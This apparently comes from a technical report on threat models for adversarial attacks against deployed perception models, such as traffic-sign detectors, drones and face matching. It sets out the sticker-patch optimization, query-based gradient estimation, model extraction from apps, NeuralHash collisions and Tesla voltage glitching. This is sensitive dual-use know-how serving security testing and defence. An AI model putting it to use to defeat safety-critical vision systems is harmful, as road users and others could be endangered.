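# Black-box and white-box threat models for adversarial attacks on deployed perception models

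## What white-box and black-box attackers are

A perception model is a trained model that turns sensor data, such as camera images, radar returns or lidar points, into labels, positions or scene descriptions. Once the model is deployed in a product, such as a car, a drone, a hospital scanner or a cloud image service, strangers control part of its input. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. How easily an attacker can make one depends a good deal on what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and its weights (the numbers that training produced), while a black-box attacker lacks them. These labels describe part of a threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and means.

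### Two stickers on a stop sign

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) stuck two printed rectangles onto a real stop sign and fed camera images of it to YOLO v2, a leading object detector at the time. An object detector draws boxes around the things in an image and gives each box a label and a confidence score. YOLO v2 divides the image into a 19 by 19 grid and proposes five boxes per cell, or 1,805 in total. For each box, it computes the probability that the box contains an object and a probability for each of 80 kinds of object. It then discards every box that scores below a threshold.

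With the stickers in place, YOLO v2 failed to recognize the sign in 85% of video frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. To a passer-by, the stickers look like graffiti. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) call this kind of attack a "hiding attack" and use "appearing attack" for one that makes a detector report a sign that isn't there.

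### The attack as an optimization problem

Write x for the camera image, y for the correct answer (here, "stop sign") and f for the model. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from y. Training adjusts the weights to make L small. An attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for a change d to the image that makes L large:

maximize L(f(x + d), y) over all d in D

D is the set of changes the attacker is able or willing to make. In most research on digital images, D contains every d whose size is below a small limit, so that nobody notices the change. The formula describes an untargeted attack, in which the attacker accepts any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular wrong answer y* and minimizes L(f(x + d), y*) instead.

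A sticker needs a different D. The attacker can't touch the sky behind the sign, and the car will view the sign from many distances and angles. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, handled both constraints inside the optimization. They took many photographs x₁, x₂, … of the sign under different conditions. A mask M sets the change to zero everywhere except where the stickers go, and a function Tᵢ rotates and scales the stickers to match the sign in photograph i. In untargeted form the problem becomes:

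maximize the average over i of L(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · d)), y)

They also added a penalty for colors that a printer can't reproduce. For each color in the sticker, the penalty is the product of that color's distances to all the printable colors, so it is zero if the color matches one of them.

The loss has to fit the model's type of output. The 2017 attack targeted a classifier, a model that returns one label for one cropped image, and its stickers turned a stop sign into "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8% of frames filmed from a moving car. The attack did not work on detectors, according to a reply from the same year, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues therefore rewrote the loss for the 2018 attack. They reduced the highest stop-sign probability in any of the 1,805 boxes until it fell below the detection threshold. They also varied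 the sign's position and size much more widely during the optimization, because the sign may appear in any of a detector's grid cells.

Even an attacker who has all the model's weights gets a patch that works best under the conditions shown in the photographs used to optimize it. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) fixed a printed patch to a stop sign and drove a camera towards it from 20 meters away, with a small, more recent YOLO model as the detector. Between 20 and 12 meters the patch had no effect, because the camera could not pick up enough of its pattern. It succeeded in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 meters and in every frame between 8 and 4. In the last few meters the rate fell to 46%, which Wu and colleagues attributed to having few close-ups in the optimization.

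### What each attacker can compute

The attacker chooses x, y, D and L freely. What separates one attacker from another is how much they can find out about f.

An attacker who has the weights and architecture can compute the gradient of the loss L with respect to the image, which shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. This uses the same backpropagation as training, but continues it back to the pixels. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy numbered AI 100-2 E2025, describes two standard methods. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. Projected gradient descent takes many steps and moves the altered image back into the allowed set after each one.

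An attacker who has no weights but receives the model's confidence scores can compute the value of L for any image they send, though not its gradient. They can estimate the gradient. Pick a direction u and a small step h, send two images, and calculate

[L(f(x + d + hu), y) − L(f(x + d − hu), y)] / 2h

which approximates the slope along u. One direction costs two queries. A color image of 640 by 640 pixels has about 1.2 million independent directions, so practical methods economize on them. Any attack that builds its input from the target's own answers in this way is a query attack.

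If the product returns only a label, small changes to the image usually leave the answer unchanged, so the attacker has no slope to measure. The attacker can instead start from an image that the model already gets wrong and move it towards x, staying close to the decision boundary (the surface in the space of images where the answer flips) and discarding any step that makes the model right again. Whether an attacker sees scores or only a label depends on the product's interface. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, contrasts a face-recognition tool that answers only "match" or "mismatch" with Google's Cloud Vision service, which returns scores for the most likely labels.

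An attacker who has neither the target model f's weights nor its outputs has to search for the perturbation d using another model. They take a surrogate g whose weights they have, choose d to maximize L(g(x + d), y), and then apply d to the target's input. This is a transfer attack, and it works to the extent that g and f make similar decisions.

### The official definitions and the usage in papers

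Vassilev and colleagues define three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the machine-learning system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (the settings of the training run), and knows of any defenses. Vassilev and colleagues concede that this is a very strong assumption, made mainly to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker has minimal or no knowledge of the system but may be able to query the model. A gray-box attacker falls anywhere in between and may, for example, know the model and its parameters but not the training data.

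That example is awkward for anyone who tests perception models, because an attacker who has the weights but not the training data can still compute every gradient in the sticker problem. The NIST taxonomy uses a looser definition for evasion attacks (its name for attacks with adversarial examples), requiring a white-box attacker to know only the architecture and the parameters.

"Black-box" is the more ambiguous term, because authors use it both for attackers who can query the model and for attackers who can't. In the NIST chapter on evasion, a black-box attacker queries the model and reads its predictions, and transfer attacks have a separate heading. Wang and colleagues use the term for an attacker who builds a patch on publicly available models and uses it, without any queries, against a commercial car whose parameters and architecture they don't know. Suya and colleagues first describe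 black-box attackers as interacting with the target through queries, but devote much of their taxonomy to attackers with no interactive access. A survey of robot security by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, also counts someone who only moves or alters objects in the scene as a black-box adversary. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a paper on traffic-sign attacks, defines black-box attacks as attacks on a surrogate of the target, but then says that attacks transferred from a white-box setting to other models commonly count as gray-box. On a plain reading, the same attack could fit either category.

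A success rate for "black-box attacks" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the attacker received the model's outputs. The table compares the NIST definitions of the terms with how the rest of this report uses them.

| What the attacker has | NIST's general definition | Term from here on |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, architecture and training data | White-box | White-box |
| Weights and architecture, but not the training data | Gray-box | White-box |
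| Architecture or training data, but not the weights | Gray-box | Gray-box |
| No internals, but answers to queries | Black-box | Black-box with queries |
| No internals and no answers | Black-box | Black-box without queries |

### Knowledge, queries, reach and the tester's access

The labels describe knowledge. People often read three further things into them, and each can vary on its own.

An attacker can have unlimited query access to a model without knowing its parameters. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware but inside a secure enclave, a protected region of the processor that keeps the parameters encrypted. The attacker can query the model as often as they like but cannot read its weights. Conversely, an attacker with a copy of the weights may have no way to send images to the particular car they want to fool, but they can run the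 copy themselves instead. Vassilev and colleagues make this distinction by listing query access among the attacker's capabilities, separately from knowledge.

Digital and physical attacks differ in reach, meaning what the attacker can alter. In a digital attack, the attacker changes pixel values directly. Eykholt and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that doing this to a car requires control of the camera or the data line behind it, and that anyone with that much control has simpler ways to cause harm. In a physical attack, the attacker changes something in the world, which the sensor then records. The same group had explained in 2017 that this is harder because distance and angle keep changing, the attacker can't control the background, a camera may not register very faint changes, and printers get colors wrong. Digital access is normal for a cloud image service, since any customer who uploads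 a file controls every pixel.

Some attacks fall between the two. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker placed on the camera, which leaves road signs unchanged but requires physical access to the vehicle. Liu and colleagues treat physical proximity as a separate dimension for similar reasons, and they add a system-level adversary who can reach network links, credentials or internal messages. Knowing a model's weights does not give an attacker any of this access. The strongest attacker that Wu and colleagues consider knows almost everything about the detector but cannot modify the digital image stream.

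A tester's access to a model is a fact about the evaluation and may differ greatly from an attacker's. Eykholt and colleagues built the two classifiers they attacked in 2017, so they had complete access to both. They argued that a real attacker could come close to this by reverse engineering a vehicle. Wang and colleagues, who tested four commercial car models from the outside, hold that no effective general method exists for reverse engineering such systems. Each team's access matched that of the attacker it had in mind, but this may not hold in other tests. A consultant who has only the finished car and finds no working patch has not shown that a white-box attacker would fail. A maker's own engineers, who have the weights, may find a patch that no outsider could have designed. The term "black-box" adds to the confusion because authors also apply it to tests. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance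 Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) develops its attack under a white-box assumption and then reports "direct black-box testing" on commercial vehicles.

### Kerckhoffs's principle, and why weights make a poor key

The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in the nineteenth century that a cipher should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. Claude Shannon later restated this as a maxim that one should assume the enemy knows the system. By the same principle, the maker of a perception model should not rely on the secrecy of its design for safety.

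It is less obvious what should count as the key, because the weights, which makers guard, are a poor match. A cryptographic key is a short random number that its owner can make different for each device and replace in moments after a leak. If a maker installs the same weights in every car of a model line, all the cars share one key, and changing it means retraining the model, validating it again and updating the fleet. Even then, an adversarial patch made for the old model may well work on its replacement, since several papers cited by Vassilev and colleagues found that different models learn intersecting decision boundaries.

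Keeping a model's weights secret protects it less than keeping a cipher's key secret. Without the key to a good cipher, an attacker can do no better than guess, and cryptographers can often prove this under stated conditions. An attacker who lacks a model's weights can still send queries or work on a surrogate model, and Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable security proofs.

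Wu and colleagues tried to build a perception system with something like a key. Their defense uses a hypernetwork, a network that generates weights for another network, to produce new detectors from random noise for each frame. They cite Shannon's maxim and grant their strongest attacker full knowledge of the pipeline except the noise. The noise works much like a key because it is random, easy to replace and out of date within a frame. However, running ten generated detectors on every frame cut throughput from 66.9 frames per second to 5.4 on the embedded computer they used, and they designed a second version that switches on the extra detectors only when a tracked object suddenly vanishes.

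The comparison to a key is also limited, because an attacker who cannot learn the noise can still generate many detectors with their own noise and optimize a patch against the average. Wu and colleagues used roughly this method to build one of the attacks they tested their defense against. Attacking the average of a cipher's keys does not break a sound cipher.

Kerckhoffs's principle is advice to designers about what to rely on. It does not establish that any particular attacker has the model's weights, and researchers disagree about whether a safety test should assume that the attacker has them.

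## Recording who can reach which parts of the system

Part of that disagreement is factual, and a tester can settle that part for a particular product before running any attack. To do this, the tester draws up an inventory of everything in the system that an attacker could use, noting who holds each item, who else can buy or download it, and how long it will stay secret.

### What goes in the inventory

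Seven items cover most perception systems.

| Item | What it gives an attacker | What tends to end its secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exact gradients for any image | A leak, a break-in, extraction from a unit, or publication by the maker |
| Architecture | A closer surrogate model | Research papers, brochures, conference talks |
| Training data | A surrogate that makes similar mistakes | The maker's use of public datasets |
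| Preprocessing (the cropping, resizing and color correction before the model) | A patch that survives those steps | Study of a unit, camera data sheets |
| Thresholds | How far the attack has to push a score | Watching when the product reacts |
| Output scores | A slope to follow in a query attack | An interface or log that shows them |
| Working unit | Private trials, as many as the owner likes | The first day of sales |

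The entry for the weights should name a version. Smith and Ingram (2025) explain in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that developers often train a model on powerful machines and then quantize it for the product, storing each weight with fewer bits so that a small computer can run it. The model on the training servers therefore differs slightly from the one in the car, and different people may hold them.

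Few makers can predict when a secret will get out, so it is more useful to record what event would expose it, such as a leak or a crashed drone, and how quickly the maker could replace the exposed item. Replacing a threshold takes one software update and replacing weights takes much longer, but the maker cannot recover a unit that somebody has bought.

It also helps to record who can alter each item. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories, argue that attackers who already have access to the computer system will often find tampering with the AI component more practical than computing adversarial examples. They might, for instance, edit the weights or slow the model down. Stopping such attackers requires ordinary computer security.

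### The four kinds of access in ATLAS

A standard checklist helps to catch whatever the list has missed. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is a public catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems, kept by a US nonprofit and last revised in July 2026. It includes four ways of having access to a model:

- Inference API access: the attacker has legitimate use of the interface through which the model answers queries.
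- AI-enabled product or service: the attacker uses a product that has a model inside it and so reaches the model indirectly. Logs or metadata may give away details of the model or its answers.
- Physical environment access: the attacker changes something in the place where the sensors collect their data.
- Full access: the attacker is white-box and also knows the list of labels the model can give.

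An attacker may have several kinds of access and use them at different stages. MITRE describes an attacker who tests an attack digitally, through an API or on an offline copy of the model, and later carries it out in the physical world. It also grades the maturity of each technique, giving API access and product access the top grade, "realized", and physical access and full access the grade below, "demonstrated".

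For a camera on a public road, the tester can tick physical access because anyone can put a sticker on a sign. The other three categories need evidence. Product access varies widely in how much information it gives. A car that shows the current speed limit on its dashboard gives the owner one label per sign, but a security camera that writes confidence scores to a log gives its owner about as much information as an API would. The tester should therefore record what each kind of access returns, as well as whether it exists.

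### How procurement changes the inventory

Procurement matters twice, first when the maker chooses its components and again when customers buy the finished product.

A customer who buys the product gets a private copy to study. A cloud provider can monitor queries, limit them or close the account, whereas a car owner can drive past a printed sign a thousand times without anyone's permission. MITRE points out that an attacker may verify an attack once and then use it against many edge devices (products that run the model on their own hardware) with copies of the same model. An attacker can therefore buy one unit and use it to test attacks on every unit with the same weights. Rentals, secondhand units and scrapyard parts make this cheaper. A maker who sells only to approved customers has to consider who they might resell to. Buying a unit alone does not reveal the weights, since the owner must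 still extract them from the hardware.

A company can expose part of a product's internals before the first sale by building it from public components. MITRE's *Model* entry describes a common arrangement in which a company downloads an open-source model and fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on a smaller, private dataset. Anyone else can download the same model to get the architecture and an earlier version of the product's weights, then use both to build a surrogate model. MITRE also notes that if the company's public files include parts of the production model, attackers can craft adversarial examples directly on those parts.

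The inventory should therefore record which published model the maker started from, how much of it the maker retrained, and where an outsider could learn this. If the maker's engineers named the base model in a conference talk, the information in the architecture row is already public.

### Two published driving models

openpilot is driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai, which sells a small camera computer that owners fit to an ordinary car. The README file for *openpilot* lists more than 300 supported cars, an open-source license and a device on open sale, the comma four. An unofficial review of the code, *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* (2026), describes the driving model as a set of separate ONNX files (a common storage format for trained models) since version 0.10. An attacker can download the model and also buy the hardware that runs it, so all of ATLAS's categories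 except the API apply at once, and the attacker hardly needs an API.

Another unofficial account, *comma.ai openpilot*, dates version 0.11 to March 17, 2026, and reports more than 20,000 users, in line with the 20,000 that the company gave the year before in *openpilot 0.10*. According to *openpilot 0.11*, the company trained the new driving model entirely in a learned simulation, in which a neural network generates the driving video. Since 2021 the models have worked end to end, without lane lines or other hand-coded features as a reference, so an attacker would try to change the path the model plans for the car rather than the label it gives a sign. Owners can install other versions of the software, so an attacker who picks out a passing car can't be sure which weights it has.

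Nvidia's Alpamayo models take in camera video and produce a planned path with a written explanation of it. Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026), a fact sheet last updated in August, lists three sets of open weights: Alpamayo 1 Nano and 1.5 Nano, with 10 billion parameters each, and Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion and was released on August 4, 2026. The training data remains private. The largest model was trained on roughly 115,000 hours of driving video, while the separate dataset that Nvidia makes available has 1,700 hours.

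The published models run in data centers, not in cars. A carmaker uses one as a "teacher" to train a much smaller "student" model for the car's own computer, a process called distillation. Nvidia expects the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around the end of 2026 or early 2027. It named JLR, Lucid and Uber when it announced the family in January 2026, but in its fact sheet it describes such companies as showing interest and warns against treating the 600,000 downloads as production use.

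Openpilot publishes the model that steers the car, so an attacker has white-box access. Nvidia publishes Alpamayo, a teacher model whose students will steer future cars. An attacker on one of those cars would have gray-box access, with the teacher model but not the student's weights. How much the teacher helps depends on how well attacks on it transfer to the student, which nobody can measure on production cars until those cars exist.

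Running the models is not much of a barrier, since Nvidia says a single GPU with 24 GB of memory is enough for the two smaller ones. TNW's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* argues that the largest model's memory needs limit it to well-resourced developers. That is fair, as the 34-billion-parameter model used about 72,000 MiB of GPU memory in one of Nvidia's tests.

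It may be hard to find out which cars use a model distilled from Alpamayo. Companies can deploy distilled models commercially without further permission from NVIDIA, so there may be no public list. But the license requires anyone who distributes the model materials to keep the notices of their origin. If a carmaker ships a model covered by this rule, an attacker might learn the model's origin from the legal notices in the car's menu.

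Alpamayo also shows why each entry needs a date. Within eight months, NVIDIA released three generations and changed the license. The earlier models were first released for research and development only, but in August 2026 NVIDIA extended the commercial license to all of them. A January entry describing a commercial Alpamayo product as unlikely would have been correct then but would be wrong now. The current fact sheet lists a hosted endpoint for Alpamayo 1.5 in one table, but according to two other passages there is none. This hardly matters to attackers, who can run the model themselves, but a tester should confirm that the endpoint exists before ticking "inference API".

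### What practitioners say outsiders can reach

openpilot and Alpamayo are unusual in being so open. To find out what is normal, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They ran an anonymous questionnaire of 43 questions from April to July 2023 and recruited through personal contacts, social media, LinkedIn and online communities for machine-learning engineers. They paid nobody. About half of the respondents worked on projects with models in production, and 9.2% were in the automotive industry or its suppliers. Each respondent chose one project and stated, for its training data, model parameters, test data and outputs, whether third parties had access, whether it was under access control, or whether it was not accessible at all.

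Three quarters of respondents (75.5%) said that outsiders could not access the model, and 7.7% said that it was public. Outputs were more open, and 49.1% made them freely available. The most common combination (32.8%) was to let outsiders submit inputs and see outputs, but not access the model or the training data. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access, and 7.4% accepted inputs without returning outputs.

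Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with what published attacks require. A white-box attacker needs access to the model and a way to submit inputs, and 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders both. When access to the model was not required, the share rose to 34.6%. Query attacks also depend on the number of queries allowed, so they compared respondents' query limits with the number of queries required by 11 published black-box attacks, taken from an earlier survey.

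| Queries an outsider can make in total | Respondents | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | about 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | about 15.5% | – |

The remaining 19.1% did not answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker, because most of the attacks need a number of queries in the range that respondents reported least often, apart from the highest range. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million. A system that allows at least 1,000 queries is open to nearly all of these attacks, and about 24% of respondents reported such a limit (the last three rows of the table). By the paper's count, an attack that needs fewer than 100 queries could reach the systems of between 28.8%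 and 44.4% of respondents. Reducing the number of queries an attack needs therefore exposes more systems, but a sizable group is exposed either way.

The survey also supports the point about ancestry, since almost half of the respondents (48.1%) said they fine-tune third-party models and only about a quarter used no third-party models. Knowing about security did not seem to make people more careful, as Grosse and colleagues found no significant correlation between respondents' security knowledge and the access they gave.

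The 4.1% figure is easy to misuse in a test plan because it counts projects whose staff say they have opened the model to everyone, not models a determined attacker could obtain. Grosse and colleagues distinguish access within a company, where they include employees and clients, from access by third parties, meaning anyone. Someone who has bought a car is a client, so a carmaker could honestly answer that third parties have no access to the model while a copy sits in every car it has sold. Grosse and colleagues also acknowledge that self-reports cover only the channels practitioners know of, and that the real threat may be higher.

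The questionnaire has other gaps for perception models. It has no question about whether outsiders can alter the scene in front of a sensor. Over half of the respondents worked with inputs of only 10 to 1,000 numbers, far fewer than in a camera image. The printed answer options for the number of queries start at "fewer than 10" and don't include "none", so some of the 36.5% may allow a few, enough to check a finished patch. The questionnaire provides no data for two rows of the inventory, because Grosse and colleagues dropped a planned question about confidence scores after pretests and discarded the answers about how secret the input encoding was. The respondents were volunteers, mostly from Europe and North America, so the paper's 6% margin of error, which assumes a random sample, is probably too small.

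For these reasons, the survey is better evidence of what companies deliberately offer than of what attackers can get. It suggests that a tester with no information about a product should expect that the weights are closed and that attackers can make either no queries or many. The tester then has to replace that guess with facts about the product in the inventory.

### Four worked examples

The four systems below are invented, and the entries are plausible guesses that a real maker would have to check. The first is a traffic-sign recognizer that a supplier provides as part of the camera unit in a mass-market car.

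| Item | Who holds it | Who else can get it | How long it stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The supplier, with an encrypted copy in every car | Nobody by purchase alone | Until someone extracts them from one unit |
| Architecture | The supplier | Readers of the supplier's papers, in part | Probably less than the life of the car |
| Training data | The supplier | Nobody, though public sign datasets resemble it | Possibly for good |
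| Preprocessing | The supplier | Anyone who takes a camera unit apart | Months after launch |
| Thresholds | The supplier and the carmaker | Owners, roughly, by watching the display | Weeks after launch |
| Output scores | The supplier | Garages, if the diagnostic tool shows them | Until a tool or its manual leaks |
| Working unit | Every owner | Anyone, from a dealer, rental desk or scrapyard | Not at all |

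The realistic attacker here buys or rents the car, designs a sticker using a surrogate model, and tests it by driving past and reading the dashboard. This is a black-box attacker with queries, but each query is slow and returns a single label. A vandal who never gets into the car is a black-box attacker without queries. If one person extracts the weights and posts them online, anyone can mount a white-box attack until the supplier replaces the weights across the fleet, and cars from other makers with the same camera are exposed too. A diagnostic tool that shows confidence scores would reveal less than the weights, but it would let the attacker see whether each change to the sticker helps.

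The other three systems are a vehicle detector on a military drone that the maker may sell only to its own government, a cloud service that compares two face photographs, and a warehouse robot whose maker fine-tuned an open-weight detector and named it in the product documentation.

| Item | Military drone | Cloud face matching | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Contractor and armed forces; secret until a leak or a lost drone | Provider only; secret until a break-in | Base model public; fine-tuned copy in every robot |
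| Architecture | Contractor; papers may hint at it | Provider; papers may hint at it | Public |
| Training data | Classified | Provider; secret for as long as it chooses | Public for the base model; warehouse images private |
| Preprocessing | Secret until a drone is lost | Partly in the customer manual | Mostly public |
| Thresholds | Secret until a drone is lost | Customers set their own | Buyers see them in the settings |
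| Output scores | Operators only | Every customer | Buyers see them in the logs |
| Working unit | Not for sale | None; an account takes its place | Any business can buy one |

For the drone, the realistic attacker is an enemy state, and the only ATLAS category open to it is the physical environment. It controls the ground that the drone flies over and can paint vehicles or set out decoys, but it can't see the detector's outputs. It has to develop attacks on a surrogate model trained on whatever aerial images it can collect. This makes it a black-box attacker without queries. It also has a large budget and a strong motive, which the inventory doesn't record. Losing a drone over enemy territory would quickly change the enemy's access, giving it a working unit to query and perhaps, with enough effort, the weights. Since armed forces have to expect losses, the tester should ask how soon new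 weights could reach the remaining drones. An export sale or a published base model would also increase outside access, even if no drone were lost.

Anyone with a payment card can reach the face-matching service, so its realistic attacker is a paying customer with black-box query access, who controls every pixel of the uploaded images and reads a similarity score for each. If a bank uses the same service to check identities, the attacker can practice on a private account before attacking the bank because, as MITRE observes, systems that rely on the same model share its vulnerabilities. MITRE's *Extract AI Model* entry describes a further step, in which the attacker collects enough answers to train a working copy and continues offline, where the provider can't observe the attack.

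The provider could return only "match" or "no match", cap the queries or check who its customers are. Each measure would weaken the attacker, but someone could reverse it next year to please a large client. Grosse and colleagues advise against security assessments that rely on such settings. Attackers' access would change more if the provider sold a version for customers to run on their own servers, because buyers would then have a working copy that nobody monitors.

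An attacker targeting the warehouse robot knows the architecture and has the base model's weights, but not the fine-tuned ones, so they are gray-box from the day the robot goes on sale. Buying a robot would also give them scores from the logs, though businesses buy robots less casually than drivers buy cars. Access to the scene is broad, because staff, visitors and anyone who posts a parcel to the warehouse can place a pattern in the robot's view.

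If the maker shipped the open-weight detector without fine-tuning it, the same attacker would have white-box access without buying or stealing anything. Replacing the base model with a private one would move the attacker back towards black-box access, but only for new robots and those that take the update. Removing the base model's name from the documentation would help much less, because earlier copies of the manual are already in circulation and an attacker could try the few popular open-weight detectors in turn.

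## Getting the model out of a purchased product

An attacker who buys a car with the sign recognizer in it owns a computer that contains the weights, but has only black-box access until they can read those weights. To do that, they have to access the model somewhere along its path from the storage chip, through main memory, to the accelerator, the hardware that does the neural network's arithmetic. Makers can protect the model at several points on this path.

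| Protection | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| File encryption | Storage chip or app package | Makes a copied model file unreadable without the key |
| Secure boot | Startup | Makes each program check the maker's signature on the next one before running it |
| Device key | A protected part of the chip | Unlocks the unit's other keys and differs from unit to unit |
| Trusted execution environment | Processor and memory | Runs code in an isolated area that other software can't read |
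| Protected accelerator memory | Accelerator | Keeps the decrypted weights out of main memory |

Encrypting a model in a product is harder than encrypting a letter because the maker can't assume that whoever holds the key is trustworthy. The product has to decrypt the model to run it, so the customer receives both the encrypted file and the key. The maker relies on the product to stop the customer from using the key to decrypt the file.

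### Models in phone apps

Phone apps are the easiest products to study in bulk. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) stored their models unencrypted, so anyone could get the model file by unpacking the app. Only 26% of the machine-learning apps from Google Play protected their models.

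Sun and colleagues then tried to extract the encrypted models. They ran the apps on their own phones and used a standard analysis tool to search memory for decrypted models. They usually found the whole model in readable form, in memory that the app was about to release. One loan app had encrypted each model separately, packed them together and encrypted the package again. This made no difference, because the app still had to undo every layer before it could use the models.

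Sun and colleagues recovered models from 18 of the 29 apps whose machine-learning features they managed to start. The paper reports this rate as 66%, but 18 out of 29 is 62%. The 29 apps are not a random sample, because the researchers favored Chinese apps with widely used models and gave up on many that required a local phone number or bank account. They also deliberately kept the attack simple, so a more persistent attacker might have recovered models from some of the other 11 apps.

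The figures describe the app stores of about 2020. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports a later search of 173,905 Google Play apps from 2021 and 2022. The researchers found 674 apps that contained TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on phones, and extracted 244 models. They looked only for the TensorFlow Lite format and did not measure how many apps used encryption, so the two counts don't show whether protection improved.

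When Sun and colleagues warned 12 large vendors, five replied, and two of those said they had no practical way to protect their models.

### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos against a database of known child sexual abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. A neural network on the phone, NeuralHash, would reduce each photo to a 96-bit code designed to stay the same if the photo was resized or recompressed. Apple outlined the method but did not publish the network's weights, although it had already shipped a version of the network in its operating systems.

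About two weeks after the announcement, a developer posted a way to extract this version and convert it to ONNX, the format that openpilot uses. Other people soon used the copy to produce unrelated images with matching codes. With the weights in hand, this is the same kind of optimization as the sticker attack. If g(x) is the network's output before it is rounded to bits, and x* is the picture to imitate, the attacker solves:

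minimize the distance between g(x + d) and g(x*) over all d in D

Researchers later showed the opposite attack too, making small changes to a picture so that its code no longer matched.

Apple responded that the extracted version was not the final one and that a second, secret check on its servers would catch false matches. The company abandoned the plan in December 2022 after widespread criticism over privacy, so nobody found out whether the attacks would have worked against the complete system. Still, within about two weeks of the public taking an interest, outsiders had extracted a confidential vision model from a consumer product and started attacking it.

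### Tesla's Autopilot computer

A car's computer is harder to open than a phone app because secure boot stops owners from running their own analysis tools on it. In December 2023, three researchers from the Technical University of Berlin presented a way around this on HW3, the third generation of the computer that runs Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance. They used voltage glitching, which briefly lowers a chip's supply voltage to cause an error. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024) explains that the glitch led the chip's security processor to accept a weakened recovery version of the Linux operating system, which allowed remote login. This gave the researchers root access, meaning full control of the operating system.

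Press reports put the cost of their tools at about 600 euros, but the labor was worth far more. Keysight describes several months of adjusting the circuit, followed by laborious reverse engineering of files in proprietary formats. Keysight, which sells test equipment, argues that any professional hardware security lab could achieve the same with commercial tools.

In their abstract for CCC, the German hacker association whose congress hosted the talk, the researchers wrote that Autopilot's security protects "the code and ML models". They claimed to have extracted "arbitrary code and user data" and several cryptographic keys, including one that identifies the individual computer to Tesla's servers, but they did not claim to have recovered the neural networks. Keysight notes that encryption prevented them from accessing some of the data.

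*Glitching AP4*, a later talk by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues on Tesla's fourth-generation computer (HW4), explains more clearly how Tesla protects the networks. Tesla's servers send the car encrypted weights, along with a decryption key that is itself encrypted for that one car. A safety processor on the car's chip decrypts the key. The chip then decrypts the weights inside secure memory in the accelerator, and they never leave it in readable form. An attacker with root access to the main operating system can therefore copy the weight files but not read them.

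The chain's weak point is the weight key, which passes through the safety processor's memory in readable form. Kühnapfel and colleagues list it among the things an attacker can extract. Someone with the key and the encrypted files could in principle decrypt the weights on another computer without breaking into the accelerator. The slides don't show any decrypted networks, though. The chip's deepest keys seem safe, because a separate cryptographic engine uses them without revealing them to any software.

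Kühnapfel and colleagues found no new defenses against glitching in HW4, and the HW3 attack also worked on it with some extra soldering. The attack succeeded in 292 of 60,083 attempts, or about once every six seconds at roughly 33 attempts per second. They measured this rate on only one chip.

A tester should assume that a small, skilled team can get Autopilot's code, which probably reveals much of the preprocessing and some of the thresholds. The weights look obtainable, but nobody has publicly shown them. This partly supports Eykholt and colleagues' 2017 argument that attackers could reverse engineer a vehicle. It is also consistent with Wang and colleagues' reply that there is no effective general method, since the Berlin team had to tune its attack to one company's board. But the basic technique, voltage glitching, is not limited to Tesla, and it also defeats the boot security of an Nvidia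 chip found in an older Autopilot computer and in Mercedes-Benz infotainment systems.

### Shielding only part of the model

Tesla designed its own chip, so it could build secure memory into the accelerator. A maker who buys a general-purpose processor may have only a trusted execution environment on the main processor, which can't easily use the graphics processor (GPU). *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that running a whole network in that environment can take up to 50 times as long. At that rate, a detector that needs 20 milliseconds per camera frame would take one second, which is too slow for a moving car.

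Designers have therefore proposed shielding only part of the network and running the rest on the GPU, in the hope that the exposed part gives little away. Zhang and colleagues tested five such schemes. Each one shields a different part:

- the last layer
- the first four layers
- the largest 1% of the weights, along with some simple operations
- a random 20% of the layers
- the non-linear operations between layers, with the exposed weights scrambled

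Zhang and colleagues' attacker starts from a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture and copies the exposed weights into it. The attacker then trains this hybrid on the product's outputs, using fewer queries than 1% of the size of the training data. The researchers ran the attack on three image classifiers, each trained on four datasets of small images, and measured the accuracy of the stolen copies.

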